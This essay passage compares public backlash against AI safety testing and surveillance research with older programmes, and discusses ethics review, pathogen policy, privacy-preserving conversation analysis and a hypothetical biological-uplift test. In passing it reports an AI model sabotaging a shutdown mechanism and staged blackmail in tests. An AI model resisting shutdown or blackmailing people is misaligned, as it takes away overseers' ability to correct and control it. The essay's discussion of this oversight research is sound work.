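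Anger did end another precaution, at least in its original form. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew a policy that had secretly limited how useful Claude Fable 5 was for AI research. Researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). An open limit might have annoyed the same people, but they would have known about it and could have chosen another model.

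### Where the older cases fit poorly

| Episode | Main target of the anger | What stopped, and who stopped it | Knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich experiment, 2025 | The test | Publication; the researchers withdrew it after a legal threat from Reddit | The full paper, though a summary survives |
| Claude Opus 4 tests, 2025 | The danger and the company | Nothing, except that Bowman deleted a post | None known |
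| OpenAI's referrals to police, 2025 | The monitoring | Nothing known | None known |
| Tumbler Ridge, 2026 | The company, for not warning police | Nothing | The chats remain private |
| Hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, 2026 | The secrecy and the limits | The hidden limits; Anthropic withdrew them | None known |
| False murder tip, 2026 | The company | Live internet access in internal evaluations; Anthropic suspended it | Some realism in testing |

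No legislature ended any of this work, and none could have done so by cutting a budget, because companies pay for most of it. Power over it lay with executives, customers and the owners of a website. Governments can still pressure AI companies through courts and contracts, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. A government institute that tested AI models would be more like DARPA, since a legislature could cut its funding after one damaging news conference.

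It is also harder to end this work by attacking one organisation. In the same week that Anthropic faced criticism over Claude Opus 4, Palisade Research, an independent group, announced that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. Anthropic could not have kept the subject out of the news by cancelling its own tests. But outside groups often can't test a model before its release, so they can't fully replace a company that stops testing.

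The most important difference is what critics want. Senators Wyden and Dorgan wanted the government to stop paying for the Policy Analysis Market. Canadian ministers want OpenAI to act on more of what it finds, the Philadelphia police want better safeguards, and Goldman wants companies to publish more about their tests. These are the views of officials and a journalist, and the loudest critics of Claude Opus 4 were developers on one social network, so these critics may not represent the wider public. Still, hardly any of them argued that the public would be safer if companies knew less about their own models.

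The Zurich experiment is the closest match to the older cases, because critics objected to the experiment itself and its results never appeared in full. Congress ended Total Information Awareness, whereas officials responded to the failure of OpenAI's monitoring to prevent a real attack by demanding more monitoring. For staged scenarios and weapons tests, a company privately deciding to test or publish less seems more likely than a public cancellation. People outside the company might not notice that it had dropped a test, whereas Poindexter's critics could see that his office had closed.

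## How can research on repellent scenarios keep its legitimacy?

Research on a repellent subject has a better claim to public acceptance if someone outside the project can stop it, if the people it affects have agreed to it or have real protection, and if the public knows it exists. There is much less evidence that these measures save a program once people are angry, and the earlier cases mostly show what can happen without them.

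| Measure | A failure it might have prevented |
|---|---|
| Authority obtained before exposure | Nobody told the American ambassador about Project Camelot's approach to Chilean scholars |
| A narrow written purpose | Critics expected Total Information Awareness to spread from terrorists to thieves |
| Outside review with power to stop the work | The Zurich ethics committee could only advise the researchers |
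| Consent or protection for people affected | Reddit users did not know they were in an experiment |
| Technical limits built in from the start | DARPA's privacy tools were unfinished when Congress cut the funding |
| Publication of results, including useless ones | Outsiders still don't know how well Total Information Awareness worked |
| Accurate names and examples | A sample screen for the Policy Analysis Market showed a bet on Yasser Arafat's assassination |
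| An informed person ready to answer within hours | DARPA had no reply ready for Senators Wyden and Dorgan |

### The National Research Council's two questions

In its 2008 study, the National Research Council proposed a framework for judging any government program that relies on information about people. Officials should ask whether the program works, and whether it is lawful and consistent with society's values. Grounding every aeroplane, for example, would prevent bombings in flight, but nobody would accept it.

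The Council lists 12 criteria for effectiveness. A program needs a clear purpose and a scientific basis. It should work in simulations and laboratories before anyone tries it in the field, first on a small scale and then on a large one. Testers should try to defeat it, as terrorists would. No agency or company should do all the testing of a system it is promoting.

Another 20 criteria deal with law and values. Officials should use as little personal data as possible and keep a tamper-resistant record of who looks at it. They should find out how many innocent people the program flags and give those people a way to correct mistakes. If the data is sensitive or secretly collected, someone outside the program, normally a court, should authorise its use. An independent auditor should check the program every year.

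The NSA's telephone program fails on both questions, since it achieved little and the law did not authorise it. The Policy Analysis Market is harder to judge, because nobody knows whether it would have worked and the answer about values depends on the contract. The Council accepts, as Senator Dorgan did, that a program can be effective and still be wrong.

The framework is a sensible checklist, but the government has hardly tried it. The Council admitted that the government had received much of the same advice before and had "largely failed to implement" it. So nobody can compare programs that followed the framework with programs that did not. The framework is also easier to apply to a finished system than to early research, which is meant to find out whether something works. The Council complained that Congress had sometimes condemned systems that agencies were only testing, and that officials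 had not been frank enough about the data they needed for tests.

### Authority and purpose

Prior approval does not guarantee that a program will survive. USAID openly approved DEEP VZN and still ended it. Secret approval also does little to earn public consent. A secret court had approved the telephone program, but the public learned of it only from a leak.

A narrow purpose is meant to prevent what the National Research Council calls mission creep. For example, officials could take a system that screens airline passengers for terrorists and later use it to catch people who owe taxes or child support. The Council would allow powerful searches for terrorists but forbid the police to use the results in ordinary cases. However, it expected people who distrust the government to find this less reassuring than a limit on collecting the data, because officials can more easily break a rule about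 how the data is used.

The telephone program supports this. Its limits on use seem to have mostly worked, yet many people still objected to the collection.

The written purpose of an AI model test should name the decision the result will inform, such as whether to release the model. Otherwise reviewers can't tell whether the test is necessary or when it should end.

### Review by ethics boards and pathogen experts

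American research ethics boards have more power than the committee in Zurich. Most federally funded research on people needs their approval, and they can demand changes or suspend a study. The harm they prevent is hard to measure, because there is no record of the injuries a study would have caused without a board's changes. A company that funds its own research often doesn't need a board's approval.

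Federal rules also tell the boards to weigh the risks to participants, but not the possible long-range effects of applying the findings. A board could therefore approve a study that treats its volunteers well but produces instructions for a weapon.

The American government has tried to fill this gap for research on dangerous germs, issuing policies in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. One weakness was that the agencies funding the research also reviewed it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), universities had prepared for the 2024 policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, when a new presidential order overtook it. The order suspended federally funded work that might make a germ more dangerous, and promised new rules within months.

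At the signing, Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, said the public could now say "no, don't take this risk". But Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without new rules and that his agency still seemed to be funding risky research.

The new US rules on high-risk pathogen research came out in July 2026. The 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 would stay suspended, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Because officials stopped the work before designing the review, for more than a year the researchers had no permanent independent body to make their case to.

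Under the new policy, the United States Government (2026) refuses to fund research that is likely to have any of seven results and could seriously harm society. The seven include helping a germ spread and recreating an extinct one. A project that might have such a result goes through several steps:

1. The lead researcher states in writing that the project might qualify.
2. The researcher and a committee at the university, with at least five qualified members, assess the risks and benefits and plan how to reduce the risks.
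3. A single national body reviews the plan, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation.
4. The funding agency decides whether to pay for the project.
5. The committee checks the project at least once a year. If it might be producing a forbidden result, the researcher must stop and report this within 24 hours.

A researcher could avoid this by stating that there is nothing to review. To discourage that, the national body can audit up to a quarter of such statements each year, and a university can lose its federal research money for up to five years if a statement is false.

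This is an improvement on letting agencies review their own grants, but the new body is less independent than it sounds. The funding agencies set it up, and the White House approves their plans for carrying out the policy. The body makes a "final recommendation", but the policy does not clearly oblige an agency to follow it. Its members are officials and experts, and universities may leave local residents off their own committees, so the public can reject research only through people it did not choose.

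The scope is also vague. A "biological agent" can be any microbe that can harm any living thing, and a project needs review if experts see a "non-trivial likelihood" of a listed result. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu. Other supporters of tighter regulation fear that the wording will complicate the rules (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026)). Some infectious disease experts warn in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that the ban could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

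*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), promises that the policy will "restore public trust". It is too early to know whether it will, because the agencies had until 18 October to create the national body and the policy sets no measure of trust.

### How to tell whether review is a ritual

A reviewer with real power may still approve almost everything. The National Research Council noted that American courts rarely refuse requests for surveillance. Officials say this is because having to justify requests to a judge makes them prepare better ones. That is believable, but the approval rate would also be high if judges signed requests without reading them.

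One way to test whether reviewers catch bad proposals is to send them some deliberately flawed ones without warning. The Council recommends similar blind tests for security systems. If reviewers catch 18 out of 20 flawed proposals, their high approval rate for real ones is reassuring, but if they catch only two, the review is a formality. The new pathogen body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, but a list of approvals doesn't show whether reviewers would have caught a flawed proposal.

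The review of DEEP VZN was evidently more than a formality, because it ended the program. But the agency was reviewing its own work, and it did so only under political pressure.

### Consent and its substitutes

The Zurich researchers could have asked their subjects for permission. Other research affects people no one can realistically ask, such as the millions whose records a computer searches. These people need other protections, including limits on the data and a way to correct mistakes.

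Some evidence suggests that safeguards change opinions. In Philip Tetlock's survey about organ sales, opponents objected less when they believed that the sales would not exploit the poor. But the policy was imaginary, and people may trust a promise in a survey more than one from a government or an AI company.

### Learning from private conversations without reading them

Anthropic has a working system for studying private conversations with its AI model Claude without showing them to analysts. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe four layers of protection:

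1. An AI model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. The system groups similar conversations and discards any group with too few people or conversations.
3. A model writes a short description of each remaining group, again without private details.
4. Another check by a model removes any description that still contains private information.

An analyst can therefore learn that many people want help with their code, but not who they are or what they wrote. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations, the system matched them to the correct topics 94% of the time. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final descriptions. Analyzing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

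In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups use the system, now called Anthropic Insights. Researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. The Stanford group found that people gave Claude tasks with serious consequences in more than half of the conversations, contrary to earlier research.

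Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how researchers first tried out their questions on public conversations, and Anthropic's lawyers and privacy staff then checked the questions. Anthropic employees read every group description before sharing it. They altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study and told the researchers why. For METR's study, Anthropic used only conversations from people who had agreed to let it improve its models with their data, though they had not consented to this particular study.

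Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results. They could not identify anyone, though they linked one group to a popular piece of open-source software. Anthropic plans to require much larger groups in future.

The audit did not settle the matter. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of the system and extracted medical histories from up to 65% of the invented conversations they tested. Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but impractical, while Annamalai and colleagues argue that opening the system to outsiders gives more people the means and motive to try it. The test doesn't show that anyone has exposed a real user, but it is good evidence that several imperfect protections can fail together and that an audit should include attacks its sponsor thinks unlikely.

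When Anthropic uses Clio to catch people who break its rules, it leaves out the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised employees can link the results to accounts. This version is closer to the selective revelation that DARPA wanted.

| | Selective revelation, as planned | Clio for research | Clio for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| What analysts see first | An anonymous answer to a query | Descriptions of larger groups | Descriptions of groups of any size |
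| When they can learn who someone is | After enough evidence and the necessary authority | Never, if the protections work | When authorised staff link results to accounts |
| Who controls the privacy protections | Someone independent of the government | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What became of it | Congress ended the research in 2003 | In use | In use |

When Clio is used for research, it protects people better than selective revelation would have, because analysts never need a name. But when it is used for safety, it lacks the most important part of DARPA's plan, an independent keeper of the data. Anthropic limits access, and when Tamkin and colleagues described Clio, it did not automatically ban anyone based on a group of conversations. Staff used it to find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, in which each conversation looked harmless on its own.

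"Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use" acknowledges that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, since it looks for patterns across many conversations. It would therefore probably not have flagged the shooter in Tumbler Ridge. A company can study many users this way without looking at individuals, but it can't find one dangerous person, so the conflict that the National Research Council saw in selective revelation remains.

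### Openness about dangerous research

The Council wanted agencies to report failures as well as successes. Suppose an agency tries 20 useless ways of predicting attacks, and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the agency publishes only the successful test, the public will think the method works.

Anthropic disclosed that in its pilot it had removed the answers to one of Oxford's questions because bad wording had probably made them misleading. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Publishing bad news is risky, as the uproar over Claude's staged blackmail showed, but the tests continued.

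Some findings are too dangerous to publish, but the public can still know that a program exists, what it is for, what it costs and who checks it. Elected representatives or independent experts can examine the secret part. This is weaker than public consent, because people have to trust someone else's judgement, but they can still object to the program. They could not object to the telephone program, because they did not know it existed. An agency that must hide a program's existence can't honestly claim that the public has accepted it.

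Careful presentation can also hide a bad program. When DARPA renamed Total Information Awareness to Terrorism Information Awareness, the change did not limit what the system could search. A useful rule is to include the fact most likely to anger people in the first public description. For the Policy Analysis Market, officials would have had to announce that people could bet on how many American soldiers would die. If they were unwilling to publish that, they should have dropped those bets.

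The same rule applies to Clio. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* states that employees have no access to raw conversations. That describes the research version, whereas in safety investigations authorised staff may read conversations that the company has flagged. The 2024 paper discloses this clearly, but few users will read a technical paper, so a short explanation for them should cover both research and safety investigations.

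Someone who knows the work should be ready to explain it within hours, because the Policy Analysis Market's defenders had less than a day to do so. None of the cases shows that a quick answer saved a program, but a quick answer can correct mistakes before people repeat them. It would also have helped the Philadelphia police, who waited weeks to hear about Claude's false murder tip.

### An example: testing help with a biological attack

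Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* includes biological threats among the dangers the company assesses in its most advanced models. In a hypothetical case, a company wants to know whether its new model would help an untrained person carry out a biological attack.

The company proposes to recruit 100 volunteers with some knowledge of biology. Half may use the model and the internet, and the other half only the internet. They will plan laboratory tasks with a harmless microbe that require some of the same skills as making a weapon. The written purpose is to decide whether to release the model with its present safeguards. The company sets a rule in advance that it will not release the model if the results are compatible with the model raising the volunteers' success rate by more than 20 percentage points.

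The 2026 pathogen policy would not require the company to have its test reviewed, because it mostly leaves out research done only on computers and only encourages organisations without federal funding to follow similar procedures. The company therefore appoints an outside panel and gives it a contractual right to stop the test, delay the release and publish its reasons. The panel rejects one task as too close to real weapons work, and the company replaces it. The panel also requires a pause if the model produces dangerous information that seems to be new.

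The volunteers learn what the test is about before agreeing to take part, and they can leave at any time. They also promise not to share the tasks.

The model runs on computers that can reach only a saved copy of ordinary web pages. Someone outside the research team checks that the computers can't reach anything else, to avoid a repeat of Anthropic's hacking tests. Two graders see the full answers, and the computers record each time anyone opens those answers.

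**The result.** Twelve of the 50 people with the model succeed, compared with eight of the 50 without it. That is 24% against 16%, a difference of 8 percentage points. The usual formula for the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 50 + 0.16 × 0.84 / 50) ≈ 0.16

so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 24. The test has not shown that the model helps, but it has not ruled out a large effect either. Under its own rule, the company can't release the model yet. With 1,000 volunteers and the same success rates, the range would narrow to between 3 and 13 points. The company could then release the model under its rule, though it would also have good evidence that the model helps a little.

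The company publishes the purpose, the rule, the numbers and the panel's objections. It withholds the tasks and answers, says publicly that it is withholding them, and gives the full report to the panel and government specialists.

Suppose a hostile newspaper story says that an AI company "trained volunteers for a germ attack" and that its chatbot made them 50% more successful. The percentage is correct, since 12 volunteers succeeded with the chatbot and eight without it. Within two hours, the scientist who ran the test explains that the volunteers worked with a harmless microbe and that a difference of four people could be due to chance. She adds that the result could also conceal a serious risk, so the company has not released the model. She does not claim that the model is safe, because the test did not show that. Reporters can also question the panel directly.

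Some readers will still think that nobody should build such a model, and explaining the test better won't answer their objection. Others will point out that the company chose and paid the panel. The panel's right to publish its reasons partly addresses this concern, but a public body with the same powers would be more convincing.

The panel must also be able to end the test altogether, for instance if the company can't protect the answers from theft. If the panel does end it, the company should not be free to release the model untested, because then a veto meant to protect the public would remove the main obstacle to releasing a dangerous model.
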